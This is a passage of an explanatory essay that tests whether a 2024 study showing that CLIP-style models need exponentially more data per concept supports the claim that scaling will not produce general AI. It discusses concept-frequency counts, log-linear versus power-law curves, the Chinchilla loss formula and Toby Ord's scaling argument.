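# Does the need for exponentially more data mean that scaling will not produce general AI?

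## The claim and the steps it rests on

Scaling means improving an AI model by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation. Much of the progress in language and image models since about 2020 has come this way. Researchers disagree about whether scaling can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of intellectual work. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) added to the doubters' case. It reported that models which connect images with text need exponentially more examples of a thing to get steadily better at recognising it.

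A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum shared the study. One reader in the discussion, who was unsure of having read it correctly, concluded that adding compute and data, as OpenAI does with its GPT models, will bring diminishing returns and will not lead to much general reasoning outside the conditions of training. On this view, AGI is unlikely without significant algorithmic breakthroughs. Another reader, who considered the study together with other work on emergent abilities and on data, came to expect AI's risks and benefits to arrive more slowly.

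Someone in the discussion also recommended a video from Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, in which Mike Pound of the University of Nottingham explains the study. The video, *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?* (2024), was out by 9 May of that year, and its description mentions diminishing returns from ever larger generative models. In *Breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further and announced that scaling will never produce AGI.

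Udandarao and colleagues conclude that image-text models generalise less than their reputation suggests and that the key to such generalisation "remains to be found". They make no forecast about AGI. Getting from their result to the forum's conclusion takes several more inferences, which depend on some technical terms.

### How image-text models learn, and how researchers test them

Developers usually train a large model in stages. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict or match very large amounts of data, mostly from the web. Post-training is all the training that follows, mainly fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Modern chatbots go through both stages, but the main image-text models in the 2024 study had only pretraining.

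The best known of these is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). One of CLIP's two neural networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length, so a simple formula, cosine similarity, can measure how well the image and text match.

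In each round of training, the two networks receive a batch of N images and their captions. That makes N² possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both networks so that the real pairings score high and the other N² − N score low. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion false pairings per batch. CLIP only has to predict which caption belongs to which picture, not the caption's exact words, and nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

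CLIP can use the same matching to classify pictures. A researcher puts the name of each category in a test into a phrase such as "A photo of a goldfish", and the text network converts the phrases into numbers. CLIP then assigns each picture to the category whose phrase matches it best. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of object, it reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images that come with the test.

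Researchers call a test of this kind zero-shot, because the model has had no training examples made for the task. The term is easy to misread. In older work on computer vision it meant recognising categories that were missing from the training data altogether. Radford and colleagues state that they use it in a broader sense, for datasets that the model has not seen, and the categories in those datasets may be perfectly familiar to it. In CLIP's case they very probably were: the developers gathered their training pairs by searching for about 500,000 terms, and these included the entries of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet takes its categories. Udandarao and colleagues go back to the older and stricter meaning. For each thing that a test asks about, they count the pretraining examples in which it appears, a number known as its concept frequency. (A concept here is an object,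 scene or action, such as a goldfish, an abbey or brushing teeth.)

### Loss, sample efficiency and two kinds of curve

Besides accuracy, a model can be measured by its loss, which is the average error of its predictions on data that its developers held back from training. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, and its loss is low if it gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls in a regular way as the model, the dataset and the training compute grow, and that some of these trends hold while the input grows more than ten-million-fold. Nobody has a settled explanation for this regularity, which *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes as an open question.

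Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if two language models reach the same loss, the one that used fewer training tokens is more sample-efficient. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models are more sample-efficient than smaller ones. This is compatible with the 2024 study's claim that image-text models are sample-inefficient, because larger models can need less data than smaller ones while all of them still need a lot.

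That complaint is based on a log-linear trend, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor *adds* a fixed amount to the output. The phrase "exponentially more data for linear improvement" describes this pattern. Suppose, for example, that accuracy on a concept rises by 8 percentage points whenever the number of examples grows tenfold. Going from 40% to 80% then takes five tenfold increases, or 100,000 times as many examples. If the model had seen 200 pictures of some bird when its accuracy was 40%, it would need 20 million to reach 80%.

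In a power law, by contrast, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The loss curves of Kaplan and colleagues have this form, so every tenfold increase in data cuts the loss by the same percentage. Both curves flatten out on ordinary graph paper and people often treat them as the same, but they imply different gains from the next tenfold increase.

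Log-linear trends also appear in fields unrelated to web data. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied computer chess, computer Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, which the forum post called similar to the 2024 study. They found that linear improvements in these five fields took exponential increases in computing power, whereas economists usually assume a power law between inputs and outputs.

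### Four steps from the study to the conclusion

The forum's inference can be laid out as follows.

1. A model's accuracy on a concept follows the logarithm of that concept's frequency in the pretraining data.
2. A whole model therefore improves only logarithmically with the total amount of data.
3. General capability therefore shows diminishing returns as developers add data and compute.
4. Scaling therefore will not produce reasoning beyond the training distribution, that is, beyond the range of material on which the model trained.

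To establish the link between frequency and accuracy, researchers need to count how often many concepts appear in real training sets and measure many models' accuracy on the same concepts. But rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. For example, the wormsnake, one of the rarest concepts in the 2024 study, is a small brown snake that a model might confuse with other small brown snakes however many pictures it had seen. To separate the effects of frequency and difficulty, researchers need to change the number of examples, keep the rest fixed and train the model again.

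The step from single concepts to a whole model assumes that the relation between accuracy and frequency stays fixed, and so does the mixture of data. If accuracy on each concept is *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f*, where *f* is the concept's frequency and *a* and *b* are constants, then a tenfold larger dataset with the same mixture raises every *f* tenfold and average accuracy by *b*. But a larger model may have a higher *a* or *b*, and a developer may collect pictures of rare things instead of more of everything. The evidence therefore has to come from series of models of different sizes, trained on data of different composition. Udandarao and colleagues found that the most capable models narrowed the gap between rare concepts and ordinary ones, which hints that size matters.

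The evidence should also come from more than one kind of model. A LessWrong forum thread about the video, also titled *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*, contains the objection that the finding may hold only for CLIP, because CLIP's training method has known flaws. The study also included 24 models that generate pictures from text, so the objection is too strong. But chatbots trained on text differ more from CLIP than those models do, so they need separate tests.

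"Diminishing returns" can refer to the gain from each *additional example* or the gain per *year*, and the strength of the step to general capability depends on which is meant. The gain from each additional example shrinks on any logarithmic curve, by definition. Whether the gain per year shrinks depends on how fast the inputs grow. In the invented example above, if the number of examples grew tenfold every two years, accuracy would keep rising by 8 points every two years until the examples or the money ran out. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about computing power. Its exponential growth under Moore's law, the long-standing trend towards denser and cheaper chips, kept progress going in their five fields, and further progress is becoming harder to afford as that growth falters. Someone who wants to predict a slowdown therefore needs figures for the supply and cost of data and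 compute, as well as the slope of a curve. They also need a measure of general capability, and accuracy at naming pictures is at best loosely related to that.

The last step goes from how fast scaling improves performance to whether scaling will produce an ability at all. Slow improvement does not rule this out. To conclude that scaling *will not* produce an ability, we need evidence of a ceiling, or evidence that the ability does not depend on the quantity being scaled. The log-linear trend is poorly suited to this purpose, because a concept with no training examples cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis. The trend describes what happens as a model sees more of something, so it does not directly support the forum's conclusion about things the model has not seen.

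Tests on unfamiliar material are needed instead, with a stated criterion for what counts as unfamiliar. A drawing of a familiar object is new in style. A familiar object in an odd setting is a new combination. A new mathematical problem may be new in some deeper way, or it may be solvable with a known trick. Good performance on many tasks can't replace such tests. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of MuZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that can play 57 Atari video games but, according to the post, could not play a 58th if given one.

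Marcus fills this gap with his own argument. He holds that neural networks generalise within the space around their training examples but have serious trouble beyond it. He argues that some cases will always fall outside that space, and that the demand for data will eventually exceed the supply. He grants that current models are more than look-up tables. His conclusion depends mainly on the premise about generalisation, which goes back to work he published in 1998. Someone could accept either that premise or the numbers in the 2024 study and still reject the other.

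### Three meanings of "scaling alone"

People who argue about whether scaling alone will produce AGI often mean different things by "scaling alone". In the narrowest sense, it means using more web data and more pretraining compute without otherwise changing the method. Concept counts are most directly relevant to this sense because they measure web data.

"Scaling" is also used more widely to mean adding compute at any stage. Developers can use it for reinforcement learning after pretraining, or to let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers have begun scaling compute at the time of use, and that the practice is now widespread. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same report, adds that improvements come increasingly from post-training. Neither method consists of showing a model more captioned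 pictures from the web, so finding out whether their returns follow the same curve requires separate evidence.

The loosest use adds better algorithms and better data to all of this. That leaves "alone" with little meaning, although it is roughly how laboratories work in practice. One commenter in the LessWrong thread finds it plausible that ever larger datasets will bring only small gains, but still expects little delay to AGI. The commenter thinks developers can build software that has existing models check their own work and make several attempts at important decisions, even if the models themselves don't get much better.

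Writers can easily slip from one use to another. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presented this as a judgement about adding computing power and data to current models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, presented it as a judgement about language models. The question's wording fits either reading, and some respondents may have been thinking of something broader than both.

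The forum's conclusion is similarly imprecise, because it makes an exception for significant algorithmic breakthroughs without defining them. If reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning counts as a breakthrough, AGI could arrive by that route and the conclusion would still be true. If it is only more scaling, the models that developers have trained this way since 2024 directly test the conclusion.

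## Counting concepts in web datasets

The first step of the forum's inference is that accuracy on a concept follows the logarithm of its frequency. The evidence for this comes mostly from counting how often concepts appear in training data. Udandarao and colleagues searched five large training datasets for the concepts covered by standard tests and compared the counts with the scores of 34 models.

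The researchers took their concepts from 27 tests. In 17 of them a model classifies pictures, in two it matches pictures with captions, and in the other eight it generates pictures from prompts. For the classification tests, the concepts are the category names. For the rest, the researchers took the nouns from the captions and prompts, leaving out any that appeared in fewer than five test examples. This gave them 4,029 concepts, including bird species, aircraft models, dishes, textures and actions.

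### Searching captions and pictures

Captions don't always match their pictures, so the researchers searched the two separately. For the captions, they reduced every noun to its dictionary form and built an index of which captions contain each noun. If a concept's name has several words, they kept the captions that contain all of them, so a caption counts towards "Kentucky warbler" even if the two words are far apart.

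No such index exists for pictures, so the researchers used RAM++, a model that labels images, to check every training picture for all 4,029 concepts. They also gave it a description of each concept, written by GPT-4, to help it handle synonyms. RAM++ assigns each label a probability, and the researchers accepted only labels at 0.7 or above. At this strict threshold, most accepted labels are right, but RAM++ misses many pictures that show the concept. A concept's frequency is the number of examples in which both the caption and the picture contain it.

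The study covers ten CLIP models trained on four of the datasets, CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M, whose names give their approximate size in image-text pairs. The fifth dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, is the training data for the 24 image generators, which include many versions of Stable Diffusion and have 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

### A straight line through averages

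The researchers grouped the concepts by frequency, averaged a model's accuracy within each group and plotted the averages against frequency on a logarithmic axis. The points lie close to a straight line. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when all points fall exactly on a rising line, is 0.99 for one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and 0.83 for another trained on CC-12M. The trend holds for different wordings of the prompt, for six measures of how well a model matches pictures with captions, and for counts based on captions alone or pictures alone. It also appears in models trained with CyCLIP and SLIP, two methods meant to make CLIP generalise better.

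The pattern is weaker for the image generators. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to the high frequency of the concepts in the prompts. Existing human ratings of the generated images did not follow the trend consistently, so the researchers ran a small test. They used Stable Diffusion to generate headshots of 360 people whose names appear in its training captions, some often and some rarely, and asked six volunteers to compare the results with real photographs. The likenesses improved with the logarithm of the name's frequency.

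Correlations near 1 describe averages over groups of concepts, so they tell us very little about how well frequency predicts accuracy on any particular concept. Suppose that accuracy rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, and that individual concepts scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the base-10 logarithm of frequency has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation across individual concepts is only about 0.23. But if we average concepts in groups of 400 of similar frequency, the scatter shrinks to 25/√400, or 1.25 points, and the averages fall almost exactly on the trend line.

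*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of language models, compares how well models understand individual medical abbreviations with how often each abbreviation occurs near its meaning in the training text. The correlations are between 0.56 and 0.72, which is strong but leaves plenty of room for other causes.

The line also bends for the most common concepts. In CC-3M and CC-12M, average accuracy drops for some concepts with more than 10,000 examples, and the uncertainty around the averages grows. Udandarao and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many very common words have several meanings ("watch", "fly", "bridge"), so their counts combine different concepts. Others are broad, like "dog", which covers animals that look very different and competes with breed names.

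### Does frequency cause the accuracy?

An earlier workshop version was titled *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2024). The subtitle of the full paper makes the stronger claim that frequency "determines" performance, and the researchers ran two controls relevant to this claim.

The first control tests whether near-copies of test pictures explain the trend. A common concept has more training pictures, so some of them are more likely to closely resemble the test pictures, and a model could do well on the concept just by remembering them. The control uses a dataset from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who had removed duplicates from LAION-400M to get LAION-200M and then deleted the 50 million pictures most similar to ImageNet's validation pictures. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million had considerably lower accuracy overall, but its accuracy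 still rose with the logarithm of frequency. Close copies of ImageNet pictures therefore do not produce the trend. The control is weaker for the other test sets because the deletion was based only on similarity to ImageNet.

For the second control, the researchers used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million synthetic images and captions with a deliberately different distribution of concepts from the web's. The log-linear trend appeared again, so it does not depend on a peculiarity of web pages.

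Neither control removes differences in difficulty. If *e* stands for how easy a concept is for reasons other than its frequency *f*, accuracy is *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f* + *e*, and a line fitted through many concepts does not recover *b*. Its slope is

*b* + Cov(*e*, log₁₀ *f*) / Var(log₁₀ *f*),

and the second term is positive if common things also tend to be easier. If ease rises by 5 points for every tenfold step in frequency and the true effect of frequency is 4 points, the fitted slope is 9, but collecting ten times as many pictures would gain only 4.

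There is good reason to suspect that rarer concepts are also harder to recognize. Many of the rarest concepts in the study, like the wormsnake, are species or aircraft variants that people also confuse. In CIFAR-10, a model chooses among ten broad categories such as ship and frog, while in CUB it chooses among 200 species of bird, and the main plots average over both kinds of test. The synthetic data help a little to separate rarity from difficulty, since a concept that is common on the web may be rare in SynthCI-30M without becoming any harder. How much they help depends on how much the frequency rankings of concepts differ between the web data and SynthCI-30M.

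The headshots are better evidence on this point than one would expect from so few, because an obscure person's face isn't obviously harder to draw than a celebrity's, yet the likeness was worse. Random errors in the counts usually flatten a fitted line, so the true relation may be steeper than the plots show. But the direction of the overall bias is unclear, so the plots cannot determine the size of *b*. It still seems very likely that frequency has some effect of its own.

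### The same long tail everywhere

Counting also showed that over two thirds of the concepts occur at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the dataset. A few concepts take up much of the data, a pattern known as a long-tailed distribution.

Largely the same concepts are also rare in each dataset. The datasets' makers selected data in different ways, yet the correlations between concept frequencies range from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M). A developer who downloads more of the web will therefore get mostly the same mix of concepts, with a rare bird still making up a small share of the data.

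Balancing a dataset across concepts is difficult. In slides about the study, Udandarao and colleagues point out that even MetaCLIP and SynthCLIP, which use explicitly balanced datasets, end up with a long tail. Some concepts overlap, so pictures of sneakers add to the count for running shoes. Others appear together in the same picture, so a developer who collects pictures of woodpeckers will also collect pictures of trees.

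A model learns little from many pairs because the caption does not describe the picture. The researchers called a pair misaligned if the picture and caption shared no concepts. By this measure, 5% of pairs are misaligned in LAION-400M, between 14% and 17% in CC-3M, CC-12M and LAION-Aesthetics, and 36% in YFCC-15M. They also checked 200 random pairs from each of four datasets by eye and got similar figures, including 7% for LAION-400M and 40.5% for YFCC-15M. The pictures in YFCC-15M come from Flickr, where people often caption a photograph with the occasion rather than what it shows. A raw count of pictures or captions therefore overstates how many useful examples a model has had, so the researchers count a concept only when it appears in both the picture and its caption.

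### "Let It Wag!"

To see how models handle rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, such as eggnog, the letter opener and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded pictures dated after January 2023 to limit overlap with the training data, then removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand, which left about 130,000 pictures. They meant to exclude concepts with no counted examples, but their statistics still include a few, such as the red-necked grebe.

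All 40 CLIP-type models tested did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet. The main text reports a drop of up to 20 percentage points, but in the appendix's full scores the drop is more than 20 points for 26 of the 40 models. The largest drop is 36.8 points, for a model that scored 57.8% on ImageNet and 21.0% on the rare concepts. The smallest is 11.5 points, for one that scored 83.4% and 71.9%. Image generators also have trouble with rare concepts. Three of them often drew the wrong thing when asked for an ocarina or a chuck-will's-widow, which is a bird.

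A less often quoted result is that, among higher-capacity models, better models have a smaller gap between their accuracy on ImageNet and their accuracy on the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!". The researchers plotted each model's "Let It Wag!" accuracy against its ImageNet accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that the gap stayed the same as models improved. The slope for the higher-capacity models is 1.58, so each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with about 1.6 points on "Let It Wag!".

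Part of this may come from measuring accuracy in percentage points, since a model that already gets 80% on ImageNet has little room to improve. The best models also tend to have better training data. Both problems shrink if we compare the errors of two models trained on the same data, LAION-2B, one with 428 million parameters and the other with 2.5 billion. Accuracy rises from 75.3% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 51.0% to 63.5% on the rare concepts, so the larger model makes about 20% fewer errors on ImageNet and 26% fewer on the rare concepts. The improvement is still greater on rare concepts, though the difference is smaller by this measure. Because both models learned from the same pictures, the number of examples cannot explain the improvement.

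### Counts before and since

Researchers counted words in the training data of language models before anyone counted concepts for CLIP. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022) linked success at arithmetic to how often the numbers appear in the training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) looked at questions about rare facts. The idea that models do worse on rare material was therefore familiar by 2024.

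Parashar and colleagues reached a similar result for CLIP at about the same time, in *The Neglected Tails of Vision-Language Models* (2024). They counted concepts only in the captions of LAION-2B and used those counts for every model, including models trained on other data. Udandarao and colleagues explain that this worked because concept frequencies are so similar across web datasets that one dataset's counts can stand in for another's. Their own contribution was to search the pictures separately, cover a wider range of datasets and add controls.

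Later work on multimodal models has moved from single concepts to pairs. Qu and Xie, in *Worse Together*, measure how often two concepts occur together, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) ) ].

The numerator is the share of training examples that contain both concepts. The denominator is the share we would expect if they occurred independently, so the measure corrects for pairs that are rare only because the individual concepts are rare. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports a strong correlation between PMI and accuracy for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. The correlation also holds for large multimodal models that use CLIP to process images and answer questions about them. The 2024 study treated every concept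 in isolation, so it left open the effect of how concepts are paired. A model may have seen plenty of examples of two things and still do worse when they appear in an unusual pair.

In language models, frequency is also related to how the network represents facts internally. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined how models encode factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a simple linear formula turns the model's internal numbers for one term, such as France, into those for the other, Paris. How well the formula works is related closely enough to frequency that the researchers could estimate how often terms occur in a different model's training data. The difficulty of test questions alone would not easily explain this result, although it too is a correlation.

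The medical study, *Diagnosing our datasets*, has a result on model size similar to the one from "Let It Wag!". Among four versions of the language model LLaMA, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the larger ones keep decent accuracy on abbreviations with relatively few examples. How often an abbreviation appears in real hospital notes has almost no relation to how often it appears in a large web-based training set (the correlation is 0.15), so an abbreviation that is rare online may be routine in a hospital.

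### When the dataset grows

Nearly all of these results come from comparing different concepts within one dataset, whereas the forum's second step is about collecting more data and training a new model. If the new model's line has the constants *a*′ and *b*′ in place of *a* and *b*, a tenfold larger dataset with the same mixture raises accuracy on a concept not by *b* but by

*b*′ + (*a*′ − *a*) + (*b*′ − *b*) log₁₀ *f*.

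Udandarao and colleagues list the effect of model size on the slope as an open question and do not claim that the constants stay the same. In their slides, they ask where the results leave them "with respect to scaling laws".

Part of the answer is in their appendix, which gives the average classification accuracy, in per cent, for concepts in each frequency range. The table below shows six of the ten models. In the model names, ViT is a type of network, B and L are a smaller and a larger size, and the last number is the width in pixels of the squares the network cuts a picture into.

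| Model and training data | 0 examples counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B-16, CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B-16, YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-400M | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
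| ViT-L-14, LAION-400M | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Accuracy rises along every row once a concept has at least one counted example, but it also differs widely between rows. On concepts with 10 to 100 examples, the ViT-B-16 network reaches 17% when trained on CC-3M and 57% when trained on LAION-400M. The LAION-400M version does better on concepts with fewer than ten counted examples than the CC-3M version does on concepts with thousands.

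LAION-400M is about 130 times as large as CC-3M, so a typical concept moves roughly two columns to the right. On a fixed curve, a concept that starts at 17% would rise to about 39%, but in the table it rises to about 71%. One plausible reason is that a model learns about feathers, beaks and perches from all its bird pictures, so pictures of other birds help it recognize a rare one.

This comparison is rough because the models come from different projects with different training recipes, and the columns do not contain the same concepts in each row. Dataset size also isn't the only thing that affects accuracy, since YFCC-15M is larger than CC-12M but gives lower accuracy in every column except the first. A model that gets 60% on concepts with no counted examples has probably seen many of them in pictures that the tagger missed.

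The slope also changes, with accuracy rising from the second column to the last by about 9 points per tenfold step for the CC-3M model and about 6 for the three LAION-400M models. The line must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which the ViT-L-14 model would reach after four more steps at 6 points each. Changing the network while keeping the data fixed also moves the whole curve. ViT-L-14, which is larger than ViT-B-32 and divides images into smaller patches, scores about 12 points higher in every column from the second onwards, roughly the gain from two tenfold increases in frequency.

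A curve can also shift in the less favourable direction. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares one language model's recall of facts with their frequency at six points in training. The correlation is weak after 20 and 41 billion tokens, reaches 0.95 by 125 billion, and is still 0.93 at 1.7 trillion. But recall in English and many other languages levels off early, though the model presumably keeps being trained on the same facts. If the initial line relating recall to frequency had stayed in place, recall would have kept rising by equal steps. A network of fixed size may run short of capacity, or the remaining facts may be too rare to learn.

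The closest thing to a controlled test for CLIP is to train the same network on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. On a fixed curve with a slope of 6 points, the larger dataset should add about 4 points. On "Let It Wag!", ViT-L-14 gains 4.4 points, ViT-B-16 gains 5.1 and ViT-B-32 gains 8.9. The comparison between concepts therefore predicts the effect of more data quite well for the two better networks, ViT-L-14 and ViT-B-16.

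Other changes improve accuracy on rare concepts much more. ViT-L-14 gets 51.0% on "Let It Wag!" when trained on LAION-2B and 63.0% when trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered dataset about half the size. The largest network trained on LAION-2B reaches 63.5% without additional data. The second step of the forum's inference is therefore a fair approximation of how more data of the same kind affects a given CLIP network, but it leaves out much of how these models improved.

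## What the mathematics of scaling curves implies

Only a few CLIP models show how accuracy changes as the dataset or network grows. Language models provide much more evidence, because researchers have trained long series of them to fit formulas to the loss. These formulas describe whole models rather than single concepts, so they are directly relevant to the forum's second and third steps, from concepts to whole models and from there to diminishing returns.

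### The Chinchilla formula

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the researchers built to test their conclusions. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

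*E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct next token. A loss of 1.69 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.69, or about 18%.

The second term, *A*/*N*^*a*, is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and ten times as many parameters reduce it by 54%. The third, *B*/*D*^*b*, comes from limited training, and ten times as many tokens reduce it by just under half. Together they make up the reducible loss.

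Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the formula, its reducible loss is about 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the data term. Gopher, an earlier model trained with a similar amount of computation, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Its reducible loss is about 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from the data term, so a larger network could have reduced the loss by at most about 0.05. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests despite being a quarter of the size.

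The formula is a fit to experiments and may fail outside their range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such laws local empirical models rather than universal theorems, because different settings give different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *E* is also an extrapolation, because nobody has trained a perfect predictor and measured its loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to models trained on a different web dataset and got *E* = 1.87, with both exponents at 0.353.

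### A power law from a long tail

One explanation for the power law is that much of what a model must learn lies in a long tail of rare items. Suppose that predicting text draws on many separate items, such as facts, words and skills, ranked from the most common to the rarest. A randomly chosen example needs item *k* with probability *c* *k*^−(1+*s*), where *c* and *s* are positive constants, and a model learns an item once it has seen τ examples of it. A short calculation from these assumptions gives the power law.

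1. A dataset of *D* examples contains about *D* *c* *k*^−(1+*s*) examples of item *k*.
2. The rarest item the model learns is the one for which this number equals τ. Its rank is *n* = (*cD*/τ)^(1/(1+*s*)).
3. The model still fails on everything rarer. The total probability of those items is roughly the integral of *c* *k*^−(1+*s*) from *n* to infinity, which is (*c*/*s*) *n*^−*s*.
4. Putting in the value of *n* gives a remaining error proportional to *D*^(−*s*/(1+*s*)).

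The smaller *s* is, the more of the total lies in the tail and the more slowly the error falls as data is added. If *s* is 1, the exponent is 0.5 and four times as much data halves the error. Halving it takes about 11 times as much data if *s* is 0.4, and about 2,000 times as much if *s* is 0.1.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived this exponent for a program that only memorises. It stores every item it meets along with the right answer and fails on anything new, so τ is 1. The curve changes with the distribution. With a finite list of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall off exponentially, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*D*, much faster than for real language models. Improvement in this model is therefore slow both because of the long tail and because the program is assumed to learn each item separately. That assumption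 would not hold for a learner that could work out rare items from common ones.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to neural networks in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They call the items "quanta" and suppose that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. To test the idea, they built a dataset of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law with *s* = 0.4. In each task, the network saw a string of 100 bits and had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The average loss fell smoothly, roughly following the predicted power law. The loss on each task, however, stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for the more common tasks.

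The theory also predicts how the exponents for model size and data should be related in real language models. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number learned is proportional to *N*, and the error falls as *N*^−*s*. The size exponent *a* then equals *s*, and the data exponent *b* should equal *a*/(1 + *a*). Chinchilla's *a* of 0.34 implies a *b* of 0.25, and the fitted value is 0.28. The match is worse for Kaplan and colleagues, whose *a* of 0.076 implies a *b* of 0.071. They measured 0.095, but under the theory *b* must be smaller than *a*.

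Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy on a concept rises gradually with its frequency, whereas the derivation assumes a single jump. The exponent is the same in both cases. Let *g* be the error on an item as a function of how often the model has seen it, and suppose *g* declines in any way until it reaches zero. The total error is the sum of *p*ₖ *g*(*D* *p*ₖ) over all items, where *p*ₖ is the probability of item *k*. Substituting *k* = *D*^(1/(1+*s*)) *u* gives the same factor, *D*^(−*s*/(1+*s*)). So accuracy on every concept can be log-linear, up to its ceiling, while the error of the whole model follows a power law. This is a counterexample to the forum's second step, which assumes that a logarithmic trend for concepts must produce a logarithmic trend for the model.

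The long tail may not be the right explanation, or the only one. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) uses the same kind of cut-off for data built from grammar-like rules. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also arrives at a power-law distribution of subtasks, but its model suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a rival account. It calculates the data exponent from how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, both of which can be measured in text. The calculated exponent agreed with the measured learning curves without further adjustment. According to *On the origin of neural scaling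 laws* (2026), models that learn to predict random walks on graphs, which contain no facts about the world, follow power laws nearly as well as models trained on language. We therefore can't infer what a model is learning from a smooth power law alone.

### A million times the compute, or ninety

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case that these curves are bad news, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He starts from the compute curve of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is training compute. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20). If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as about the 11th power, and the parameters as about the 13th. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely regard a problem as tractable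 if the resources it needs grow even nearly that fast.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but it applies to the total loss, including any part that no model could remove. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a term for this irreducible part, although they also wrote that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. The Chinchilla formula includes such a term, so we can use it to calculate what it takes to halve only the reducible part.

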